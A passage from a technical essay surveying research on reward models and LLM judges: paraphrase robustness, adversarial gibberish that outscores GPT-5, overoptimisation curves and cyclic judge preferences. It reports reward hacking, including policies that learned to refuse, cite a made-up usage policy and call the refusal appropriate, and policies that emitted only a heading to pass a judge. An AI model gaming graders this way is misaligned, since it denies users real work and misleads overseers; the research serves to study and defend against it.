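| Reasoning | Penalty | 84.9% | 69.1% | 5.5 | 16.6 |

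The last column is surprising because training used only paraphrases, yet the model became more robust to ciphers, typing errors and misleading comments. On hard chat, paraphrases still lowered its performance by almost as much as before. Part of the benefit came from having more data. When Wu and colleagues added the paraphrases as ordinary training examples with the original scores, they got roughly half of the improvement on the other alterations.

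The penalty lowered accuracy on the original benchmark by 1.7 to 5.7 points. The model may have lost some ability to tell good responses from bad, or it may have lost cues that happened to work on RewardBench, as the box did. The table doesn't show which. In safety, the penalised model is more consistent but has lower accuracy both before and after alteration. In the extreme case, a model that gave every response the same score would incur no penalty.

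Some evidence suggests that the trade-off is worth making. Wu and colleagues generated 64 answers to each prompt and selected the one each reward model scored highest. A language model judge rated the penalised model's selections as better in up to 59% of comparisons, and the advantage remained when they compared only answers of nearly equal length. However, the same language model had written the paraphrases, so a human comparison would be more reassuring.

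### Newer reward models

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) rebuilt the benchmark for reward models based on Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, and describes large drops after minor edits. Work from 2026 puts more recent models through harder tests.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* searched for paraphrases that would flip a reward model's ranking of two responses. At each step, the method finds the five words or word fragments in each response to which the score is most sensitive, and GPT-4o rewrites them while trying to keep the meaning. The search stops when the ranking flips or after 15 rounds. On pairs about harmlessness, it flipped 41% of one Skywork-Reward-V2 model's correct rankings and 38% of another's. On questions about common misconceptions, it flipped more than 60%, but the models had ranked under 30% of those pairs correctly before the search, so there were few correct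 rankings to flip.

These figures measure how often at least one paraphrase flips a ranking, which is a more demanding test than reWordBench's single paraphrase. The search is also biased towards rewrites that change more than the wording, because it stops at the first one that flips the ranking. In one example, a user says they feel better when drunk. The better reply begins "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down", and its rewrite begins "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding". The rewrite gives the same advice in a breezier tone, so a person might reasonably like it less.

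The same study offers evidence on whether a model's internal activations reflect a difference that its score does not. A classifier using a sparse decomposition of one model's activations distinguished flipped pairs from untouched ones 95% of the time, while a classifier using the raw activations performed close to chance. But the first classifier's accuracy fell to 73% when Claude wrote the paraphrases instead of GPT-4o, so it had partly learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. A learned correction to the scores, based on the same decomposition, restored the right order in only about a fifth of the flipped pairs.

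Reward models differ a lot in how fragile they are. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested 26 of them and found that changes to response style did more harm than changes to prompts. Of ten kinds of change, two significantly harmed the recent Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and seven harmed the older internlm2-7b-reward.

A good test should allow for the fact that users sometimes ask for a particular style. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four responses in different styles to each of 1,097 tasks, then wrote prompts that each call for one of them. One prompt wants a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another wants an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. The ranking should change between those two prompts but stay the same across three wordings of either one. The best of 24 models picked the right response 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Reward models tended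 to combine accuracy with consistency across wordings better than language models used as judges, which showed a clearer trade-off between the two. The measure of consistency is strict because all four responses must keep their exact order under all three wordings, so a swap between two responses the user didn't want counts as a failure even though it would do little harm.

Rewording can also change a verdict of success or failure. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that judge whether a robot has carried out an instruction, rewording the instruction while keeping the recorded behaviour the same. When the wording switched between describing an action and describing its goal, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout, both general-purpose models from 2025, changed their verdict on more than half of the recordings. A few of these changes may be fair, because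 a robot can reach a goal without performing the named action, but it is hard to explain so many that way. Models trained specifically to judge robots changed their verdicts much less often. Some models in the study were accurate on average but still changed their verdicts under rewording, while others were consistent but systematically wrong.

### Why "best" is not the reverse of "worst"

All of these tests sample a few rewrites out of a vast number. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* avoided sampling by limiting each answer to a single token, which is a word, a fragment of a word or a symbol. For its questions about the greatest, best and worst things ever, it used each of ten reward models to score every token in that model's vocabulary as the answer. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma's has about 256,000.

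One might expect the ranking for "worst" to be the ranking for "best" turned upside down. It wasn't. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few scored well on both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", a recent coinage for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. This makes sense if the score combines two things: how acceptable a token is as an answer to anything, $a$, and how good the thing it names is, $v$. Roughly,

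$$r_{\text{best}}=a+v,\qquad r_{\text{worst}}=a-v.$$

A fragment of computer code has a very low $a$ and scores poorly as an answer to both questions, while "Depends" has a high $a$ and scores well on both. The rankings would be exact opposites only if every token were equally acceptable. So the asymmetry is not a sign of incoherence, and a sensible human grader's rankings would show it too.

A model with a low $a$ can still make a serious error, such as consistently marking down terms for identity groups however the question is worded. Searches over slightly longer answers found the word "Jews" in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. The study suggests that terms for identity groups appear too often in the rejected examples used to teach harmlessness.

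The lists of top answers contain small violations of invariance, though the study doesn't present them that way. One Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" at 4.56, "felicity" at 4.47 and "love" at 4.34. If these scores rank things rather than strings, love is both above and below felicity. The capitals may add some emphasis, but they hardly change what the word refers to. The differences are tiny on a scale that runs down to about −9.6. A Llama-based model from the same developer scored "LOVE" and "love" further apart, at 3.25 and 2.28, with "imagination", "opportunity" and "loyalty" in between.

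### Differences that come from pretraining

Those two models differed on much more than capitals. The Gemma-based one scored love highest and slurs and words for violence lowest. The Llama-based one scored freedom highest, and its lowest-scoring items were mostly fragments of code. The study also had all ten models rank more than 7,000 things, people and concepts from a website where visitors vote on which of two they rank higher. The average rank correlation between two models (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.55, meaning they ordered about 78% of pairs the same way. Between a model and the website's voters it was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. The top-ranked item was "Unconditional love" for five models, "Sports bra" for one, and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for another.

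Reward models can disagree with each other and still each be coherent, just as two people with different tastes can. But their disagreement does suggest that the preference data leave much of a model's ranking undetermined, and that something else influences it. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) traced part of the disagreement to the language models from which developers build reward models. Across 54 wordings of the greatest-thing and worst-thing questions, Llama-based reward models gave relatively high ranks to words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", as answers to the positive questions. Gemma-based ones favoured words about communion, such as "love" and "friends". The pattern reversed for the negative questions, as it should if these are real differences in the models' preferences. The original language models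 show the same difference in the probabilities they give to these words, even before any instruction training.

To rule out other causes, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data with identical settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start. With about 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. It took around 100,000 comparisons or more to largely remove the gap, and even then both models still differed from a third one based on Qwen. One published pair of reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text.

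A preference that holds across dozens of wordings, and reverses when the question is reversed, is much closer to a coherent value than the preference for boxed answers is. But the people who supplied the comparisons weren't asked about it.

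## Adversarial inputs found by direct search and by policy training

A paraphrase test starts from a sensible answer and stays close to it. Someone who only wants a high score can instead search all possible strings, including ones no person would write. Whether the reward model has exploits is a separate question from whether a particular optimiser, such as ordinary policy training, would ever reach them, because a top-ranked bad string does no harm if nothing produces it.

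### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, settle the question of existence for two leading reward models. They trained a language model to write text that a reward model would score highly, but a fixed substitution $\Phi$ replaced the tokens it wrote before the reward model read them. Fluent sentences therefore arrived as gibberish. With $\pi$ for the attacking model and $r$ for the score, the search problem is

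$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,\Phi(y))\big].$$

This is the usual objective of policy training with the substitution added and the penalty for drift removed. The search uses nothing but the scores, and it never checks whether the text means anything. (An earlier attack, by Bukharin and colleagues, also trains a model to find exploits, but it stays within readable language.)

Zhang and colleagues tried two substitutions against each of two reward models. The one built on Llama ranked first on RewardBench 2. For each of 100 prompts, they compared eight pieces of gibberish with an answer by GPT-5.

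| Text | Mean score (Llama-based) | Outscored GPT-5 | Mean score (Qwen-based) | Outscored GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random gibberish | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Trained gibberish, reading tokens with another model's vocabulary | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Trained gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

These wins are large. For a 16-point lead of the gibberish over the GPT-5 answer, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people would choose GPT-5's answer about once in ten million comparisons.

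Random tokens score far below real answers, even though they are about as unlike the reward model's training data as text can be. This rules out the explanation that the reward model gives high scores to anything unfamiliar. Shuffling the vocabulary wasn't enough to produce high scores either. Before training, the attacker's text with the shuffled vocabulary averaged −18.15 under the Llama-based model, and only about 1% of the texts beat GPT-5. So the reward model scores nearly all gibberish correctly, and the search found rare exceptions.

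The baseline also helps test coherence. Pure gibberish has no clean version to compare it with, but it can be compared with other gibberish. A person who asked for a short story and got a page of scrambled tokens would not care which page it was, so it seems fair to count both as the same outcome, "no answer". The Llama-based model ranks that outcome below GPT-5's answer when the tokens are random and above it when they come from the trained attacker. With the shuffled vocabulary, this happened on all 100 prompts. No value function over outcomes can reproduce those strict preferences. This argument requires only one human judgement, that neither page says anything, and that judgement is easy to make.

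To test how local the fault is, Zhang and colleagues truncated one set of gibberish texts from policy training at intervals of 256 tokens and scored the truncated versions. The shortest scored below zero, and longer ones had modest positive scores. The average was only about +7 at 1,792 tokens, but rose above +30 when the last 256 tokens were included.

Without its ending, a near-perfect exploit scores lower than an ordinary answer. If the reward model gave high scores just for the kind of fragment the attacker had learned to repeat, the score should have risen as fragments were added. The low score of the incomplete text suggests that the high score depends on a particular combination of content and length, and that the fault covers a small region even among similar strings. But the region can't be too small, because the attacker landed in it on almost every try and for prompts it had never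 seen. The score also jumps at the end partly because training rewarded only the finished text, so nothing pushed the attacker to make the earlier parts score well.

### How far away an exploit is

The attacker in these experiments wrote through a substitution and was not penalized for drifting from its starting point. A policy in ordinary training starts out writing fluent text and may be penalized for drifting from that starting point. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example of the effect such a penalty can have.

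They searched for high-scoring token sequences against a reward model called Starling by repeatedly swapping tokens. Their best find scored about 2.57 above the average for ordinary answers from a Llama chat model. The chat model's log-probability of writing it was about −1,340, which is a probability of roughly one in $10^{582}$. Suppose a policy behaves like the chat model 99% of the time and produces the exploit the other 1%. If $\alpha$ is the share of exploits and $q$ their original probability, the divergence from the chat model is approximately

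$$\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{q}=0.01\times(-4.6+1339.7)\approx 13.35.$$

This divergence raises the average score by only about 0.026. An optimiser could raise it far more with the same divergence. Best-of-$n$, which takes the highest-scoring of $n$ ordinary answers, has a divergence of $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, so 13.35 corresponds to taking the best of about 1.7 million. The optimal policy from the first section multiplies each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so an advantage of 2.57 makes up for the exploit's low probability only if $\beta$ is below about 0.002. A policy under any normal penalty would therefore not use this exploit.

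This is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. Some developers set the penalty to zero, so training avoids the exploit only if the policy never happens to sample it. A policy can also reach an exploit gradually. In the shuffled-vocabulary experiment, about one text in ninety already beat GPT-5 before training began, which was enough for training to build on, and the share rose to 100%.

### Why ordinary training selects for errors

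An exploit can also resemble ordinary text much more closely than scrambled tokens do. Let $V$ be an answer's true quality and $X$ the reward model's error, so that the score is $U=V+X$. Training raises $U$, but we can't tell from the score which part went up.

If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of an answer that scores $u$ above average is

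$$u\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

above average. Suppose errors have half the standard deviation of quality. Then 80% of any advantage in score is real, and an answer that scores 3 above average is on average 2.4 better, with 0.6 of luck. The score exaggerates the gain, but a higher score still means a better answer, however hard one optimises.

Rare large errors behave differently. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model makes no errors except that it adds 10 points to one answer in 100,000, regardless of quality. Suppose we then keep only the answers that score above some threshold.

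| Score must exceed | Share of exploits among answers kept | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 3.3 |
| 4 | 24% | 3.2 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.1 |

Up to a threshold of 3, the exploits have little effect, and the reward model would look nearly perfect to a developer who checked the results. At 5, honest answers good enough to pass are so much rarer than exploits that almost everything selected is an exploit, and average quality falls back to near zero. Selecting for high scores is enough to cause this, even if the search isn't especially clever.

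Kwa and colleagues prove a general version. An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is sufficiently heavy compared with that of quality, expected quality returns to the average as the required score rises. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A drift penalty doesn't prevent it, because a policy can reach any average score with arbitrarily little divergence by producing extremely high-scoring outputs extremely rarely. If the tails are light, the error is independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

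Kwa and colleagues sampled text and plotted the scores that two real reward models gave it. Most of the plots looked roughly normal, which points to light tails. Because sampling gives little information about extremes, they also ran the token search described above, and it found no very high scores either. Later results make these findings look less reassuring. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the spread among eight random texts for the same prompt implies a standard deviation of about 0.6. Trained gibberish, with a mean score of +33.64, is then more than fifty standard deviations above the random average. Random samples alone would have given no hint that such scores were possible. Zhang and colleagues tested different reward models, but they also used a much stronger search.

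### The overoptimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements of how this kind of pressure affects quality. Asking people to judge quality at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

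The gold score first rose and then fell, while the score under optimisation kept rising. With $d$ for the square root of the divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model (this $\beta$ is not the weight of the drift penalty). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

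In the best-of-$n$ form with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, true quality is $d(1-0.1d)$. Its slope, $1-0.2d$, reaches zero at $d=5$. For comparison, we assume that the score being optimised rises by 1 for each unit of $d$.

| $d$ | Divergence | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 56.25 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 144 | 12 | −2.4 |

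Quality peaks at 2.5 when $d=5$ and returns to its starting value at $d=10$, even though the score is then at its highest yet. At the peak, only half of the apparent improvement is real. Under the reinforcement learning formula, quality declines more slowly, and the gains vanish at $e\approx 2.7$ times the peak's distance instead of twice.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better gold scores after optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. The drift penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the policy drifted but didn't improve the gold score at a given amount of drift. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

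The formula for selection shows that independent normal errors can't produce the decline. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the reward model's failures to text unlike its training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the model learns to reward length without learning where extra length stops helping.

These curves measure error against the gold model, which is itself a reward model. If the gold model and the smaller ones share a fault, a policy that exploits that fault appears to improve.

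### What later work has changed

The same rise and fall in quality occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula found for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on the comparisons, with GPT-4 judging quality.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer one. They prove in a simplified model that the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

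$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\;K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the divergence that the policy may use. The reason is fairly intuitive. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and nobody can do better than to pick the best of those. If quality is normal, the best of $2M$ draws lies about $\sqrt{2\ln 2M}$ standard deviations above average. Beyond that point, extra divergence buys nothing that the data can support.

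Under this rule, more data raises the achievable gain only slowly. In the rule's simplest form, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by 41%. The rule also implies that developers should let the policy drift further only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a 70-billion-parameter gold model and smaller learned ones, the predicted dependence on $M$ explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak quality. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fit about as well as its square root, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

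The most awkward finding for the gold-model method comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They repeated Gao and colleagues' design with language-model judges that grade each answer from 0 to 9. When the judge used in training graded immediately, its grades rose while the gold judge's fell, which is the familiar pattern. Judges that reasoned before grading seemed to solve the problem, since policies trained against them also earned very high grades from the gold judge.

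When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the policies had learned to refuse the request, cite a made-up usage policy, and add an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. This strategy earned undeserved high scores from the gold judge and from GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark, where a policy with only 8 billion parameters won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. A rising gold score therefore doesn't prove that quality is improving. Liu and colleagues saw no effect from the drift penalty and left it out.

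Tests of a reward model on a fixed set of answers do little to predict this. In the same study, the two kinds of judge agreed with the gold judge about equally well after fine-tuning, yet they produced completely different policies. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes a similar gap for process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. Policies trained against these models earned near-perfect scores while the accuracy of their answers stagnated.

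### A judge that accepts empty answers

Sometimes a policy finds an exploit that a person could easily have written. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report finding one by accident while training a 7-billion-parameter policy to answer questions, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. The judge's task should have been easy, because it was given the question, the policy's response and a reference answer, and only had to reply yes or no to whether the response matched the reference.

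During training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. By the end, 94% of them consisted only of the same two-word heading, which would normally introduce a solution. The judge accepted about 90% of these responses. The divergence rose sharply even though training included a small penalty for drift.

This exploit was probably much easier to reach than gibberish. A model that has learned to show its work often begins with such a heading, so the policy only had to learn to stop there.

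Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten contentless responses to five sets of questions. Some of the responses were headings or opening phrases in several languages, and others were punctuation marks or a blank. None of them answered the question, so the correct verdict was always "no".

| Judge | Accepted on average | Highest rate for any response on any set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
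| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with 20,000 truncated answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Some of these errors are also failures of description invariance. On one set of mathematics problems, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank response 57.7% of the time and a lone comma 9.6% of the time. Neither contains an answer, so a judge has no reason to treat them differently.

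The last row shows the effect of the remedy. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from the existing training data, had GPT-4o mini write solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each, which usually announces what the solution will do. They labelled all of these fragments as wrong and trained the judge on them together with the original 160,000 examples. The ten test responses were not among the fragments, so the judge did not improve by memorising them.

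Training on the fragments also didn't make the judge too strict. Its agreement with human graders (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the judge trained without the fragments, and its accuracy on a hard public benchmark was about two points higher. But comparing the new judge with GPT-4o or the large Qwen model overstates the benefit of the fragments, because ordinary training on graded answers had already cut the small model's average from 12.6% to 1.1%. The fragments account only for the remaining reduction. Zhao and colleagues tested the new judges on fixed responses and didn't train another policy against them, which would have been a harder test.

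*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) offers a plausible explanation, from a very small experiment, of why training would settle on one heading for every question rather than any other wrong answer a judge might sometimes accept. Under the optimal policy for a given drift penalty, two outputs with the same score keep the relative odds they had in the starting model. If the starting model gives the right answer ten times as often as some wrong answer that the checker also accepts, the optimal policy does too. The optimal policy would then inherit exploits from the starting model but never amplify them relative to correct answers.

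Real training differs from this because all prompts share one set of weights. When a checker accepts a wrong answer on one prompt, the update makes that answer slightly more likely on others, and when it rejects the answer, the update makes it less likely on others. Li and colleagues trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted one wrong answer per problem. At the start, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. Training cut that share to 2.5% when each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, but the share averaged 16% when all 64 had the same one.

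The ten runs behind that average ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median of 11%, slightly below the starting value. At a higher learning rate, all ten runs showed a large rise. When each problem had its own copy of the model, the result no longer depended on how many problems shared the wrong answer. So training is most likely to find exploits that work on almost every problem and that the policy already produces occasionally, such as a heading that a judge accepts for most questions.

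### Why the exploits are there

One explanation is that labellers mostly compare plausible answers, so the data are too sparse to determine the score on unusual text. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested this with 25 reward models that performed almost identically on familiar data. On unfamiliar data their scores diverged, especially when the models came from different pretraining runs, and policies became tuned to the particular reward model used to train them.

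Sparse data can't fully explain exploits, though. In Aouad and colleagues' model, the ideal reward model gives every response its expected quality given the comparisons, so a response the data provide no information about gets the average. Optimising against such a score can stop helping, but it can't make things worse. An exploit also requires the reward model to give a very high score where it has no evidence. Sparse data explain why training doesn't correct that score, but not how it arises.

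An input can score highly because of a spurious feature, a trait that accompanies better answers in the training data and that the reward model learns to reward. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to favour apologies, and a policy that apologised more and more until training collapsed. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that irrelevant features, noisy preferences and missing information all make a model more likely to learn the wrong reward. Optimisation then moved the policy away from the training data, towards behaviour with a high learned reward and a low true reward. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) treats reliance on spurious features as the typical cause of reward hacking.

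The two explanations lead to different predictions. If sparse data cause an exploit, it should be an accident of one training run, and a second reward model trained on the same comparisons should mostly be immune to it. If the cause is a spurious feature in the data, the second model should learn it too, and more comparisons of the same kind won't help. Invented usage policies and empty headings fooled judges from several developers, which fits a shared cause better than separate accidents. It is less clear which explanation fits the gibberish. No trait a person could name seems to account for it, and the sudden rise over the last 256 tokens looks more like an accident. But Zhang and colleagues ran a separate search against each reward model, so their results don't show whether gibberish that fools one would fool the other.

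Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large model, when given a reference answer to judge a response against, tends to solve the question itself and compare the reference with its own solution, overlooking the response. Removing the question from the instructions reduced the large Qwen judge's acceptance of contentless answers to grade-school arithmetic problems from 87.6% to zero, which gives their explanation some support. But on general reasoning questions acceptance fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation can't be complete.

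Selection of the largest errors explains why optimisation finds a reward model's errors, whatever caused them, so it is compatible with the other explanations. It also explains why a reward model's average accuracy is a poor guide. The optimal policy weights each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, so an error among the highest scores matters exponentially more than one among lower scores. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) derives this formally and concludes that overoptimisation comes mainly from inaccuracy in the high-reward region.

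The cause of an exploit affects what we can infer from it about the model's preferences. A preference for apologies follows a simple rule, so it looks like a bad learned value. The gibberish is much stronger evidence of local incoherence, because cutting off the end changes its score by more than 20 points even though the text was already meaningless.

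## Cyclic choices in language models that judge pairs

Unlike a reward model, a pairwise judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when the wording of each answer stays the same.

### A judge with three criteria

Suppose a judge compares answers on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and picks whichever answer wins on at least two of them.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
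| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

A judge that prefers whichever answer wins on more criteria can make cyclic choices. This happens when A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. A majority of labellers can produce the same cycle, but here a single judge produces it. Each criterion gives a transitive ranking and the judge applies the same rule every time, but the rule ignores how much an answer wins by. If the judge instead scored each answer on every criterion and compared the totals, its choices couldn't cycle.

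Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, distinguish cycles caused by combining criteria from cycles within a single criterion. They gave a judge model checklists for 100 prompts and asked it either for one verdict on the whole checklist or for a separate verdict on each item. Asking about each item separately produced fewer cycles but didn't eliminate them, so combining criteria is only part of the cause.

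Cycles were frequent under both methods when each prompt had enough answers, partly because more answers form more triples that could be cyclic. Ten answers form 120 triples, so if each triple had a 1% chance of being cyclic, independently of the others, 70% of prompts would have at least one cycle.

### What a single score loses

Liu, Long and colleagues proved that, ties aside, scores can match any set of pairwise choices that contains no cycle. One way to find such scores is to start with any response and repeatedly move to one that beats it. Without a cycle, this walk never returns to an earlier response, so it ends at one that nothing beats. That response gets the top score and is removed, and repeating the process on the rest gives the next-highest score, and so on. Any longer cycle includes three responses that form a cycle themselves, so checking every triple is enough to rule out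 cycles.

An exact Bradley-Terry fit requires more than transitivity, because the scores must also match how often each response wins. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the condition that the log odds must sum to zero around every loop. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each pair has log odds of 1, so A must beat C with log odds of 2, or 88% of the time. A judge that picks A over C only 73% of the time is still transitive, but no Bradley-Terry scores reproduce all three rates exactly.

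Developers can still fit scores to cyclic data. Here is the best Bradley-Terry fit to one judge whose choices are cyclic, with the same number of comparisons for each pair.

| Choice | Judge | Fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 70% |
| B over C | 60% | 40% |
| C over A | 60% | 40% |

The scores rank A first, C second and B last. Any ranking must contradict at least one of the judge's three preferences, but this one contradicts two. The fit matches each answer's total number of wins, so A ranks first because its large margin over B outweighs its narrow loss to C. A policy trained against these scores would learn to give answer A, although the judge usually prefers C to A.

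If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, then comparing everything with one fixed baseline puts A first when the baseline is B, B first when it is C, and C first when it is A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that rankings of language models can depend on the baseline in this way, and recommends comparing every pair and then fitting Bradley-Terry scores. That removes the dependence on the baseline, but the fitted ranking still has to contradict some of the judge's choices.

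### Could one ordering plus noise explain the choices?

A few observed cycles are weak evidence that a judge has cyclic preferences. A judge that chose at random between the items in each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of triples on average, since two of the eight possible results are cyclic. A judge with a consistent ordering would also produce some cycles if its choices were noisy.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether noise alone could explain cyclic choices. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. The models chose which US city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, which joke is funnier, and which person a self-driving car should sacrifice. Each model compared every pair repeatedly, under four wordings of the instructions and in both orders, with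 random letters as labels.

The test relies on *strong stochastic transitivity*. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$. The condition is

$$p_{ij}\ge\tfrac12\ \text{ and }\ p_{jk}\ge\tfrac12\;\Rightarrow\;p_{ik}\ge\max(p_{ij},p_{jk}).$$

If $i$ is above $j$ and $j$ is above $k$, the gap between $i$ and $k$ is the widest of the three, so the choice between them should be at least as clear as the other two. Every model with one set of scores and independent, identically distributed noise, including Bradley-Terry, satisfies this condition. Chawla and colleagues measured the average shortfall in $p_{ik}$ and compared it with simulations in which the chance of winning depended only on the gap between two items' overall win rates.

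The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. When the researchers analysed each wording and order separately, the real shortfalls were still larger in all 28 combinations of model and task. The typical difference ranged from 0.02 percentage points (Qwen 3.6 35B on cities) to about 9 (OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas).

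A judge can violate this condition without choosing in a cycle, and its choices can still seem reasonable. Suppose a judge is torn between two very different essays, X and Y, and picks each half the time. Correcting one spelling mistake in X gives X′. The judge picks X′ over X 99% of the time but X′ over Y only 51% of the time, whereas the condition requires at least 99%.

The control for labels is also weaker than the controls for wording and order. The published procedure assigns letters to the two items in each pair once, and each item keeps its letter in all of that pair's comparisons. A model's bias toward one letter would therefore push the pair's result the same way under every wording and in both orders, and could be mistaken for structure in the preferences.

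### Several orderings in one model

Chawla and colleagues' explanation is that a language model has several orderings and draws one of them at random each time it answers. With $\pi_k$ for the probability of ordering $k$, $\theta_{ik}$ for the score of item $i$ in it, and $\alpha_k$ for the share of choices made by coin toss,

$$p_{ij}=\sum_k \pi_k\Big[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\Big].$$

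This easily accounts for the essays. The judge uses an ordering with both versions of X above Y half the time, and one with Y above both the other half. Each ordering is coherent, but the averages break the condition. With three orderings like those of the three criteria, the averages would form a full cycle.

The researchers fitted up to five orderings for each model and task. They report the effective number of orderings, which is 2 when two orderings are equally likely and close to 1 when one is much more likely than the rest.

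| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

(An asterisk marks a fit that converged poorly. Values near 5 are at the limit of the method, which recovered up to four orderings well in simulated data but did worse with five.)

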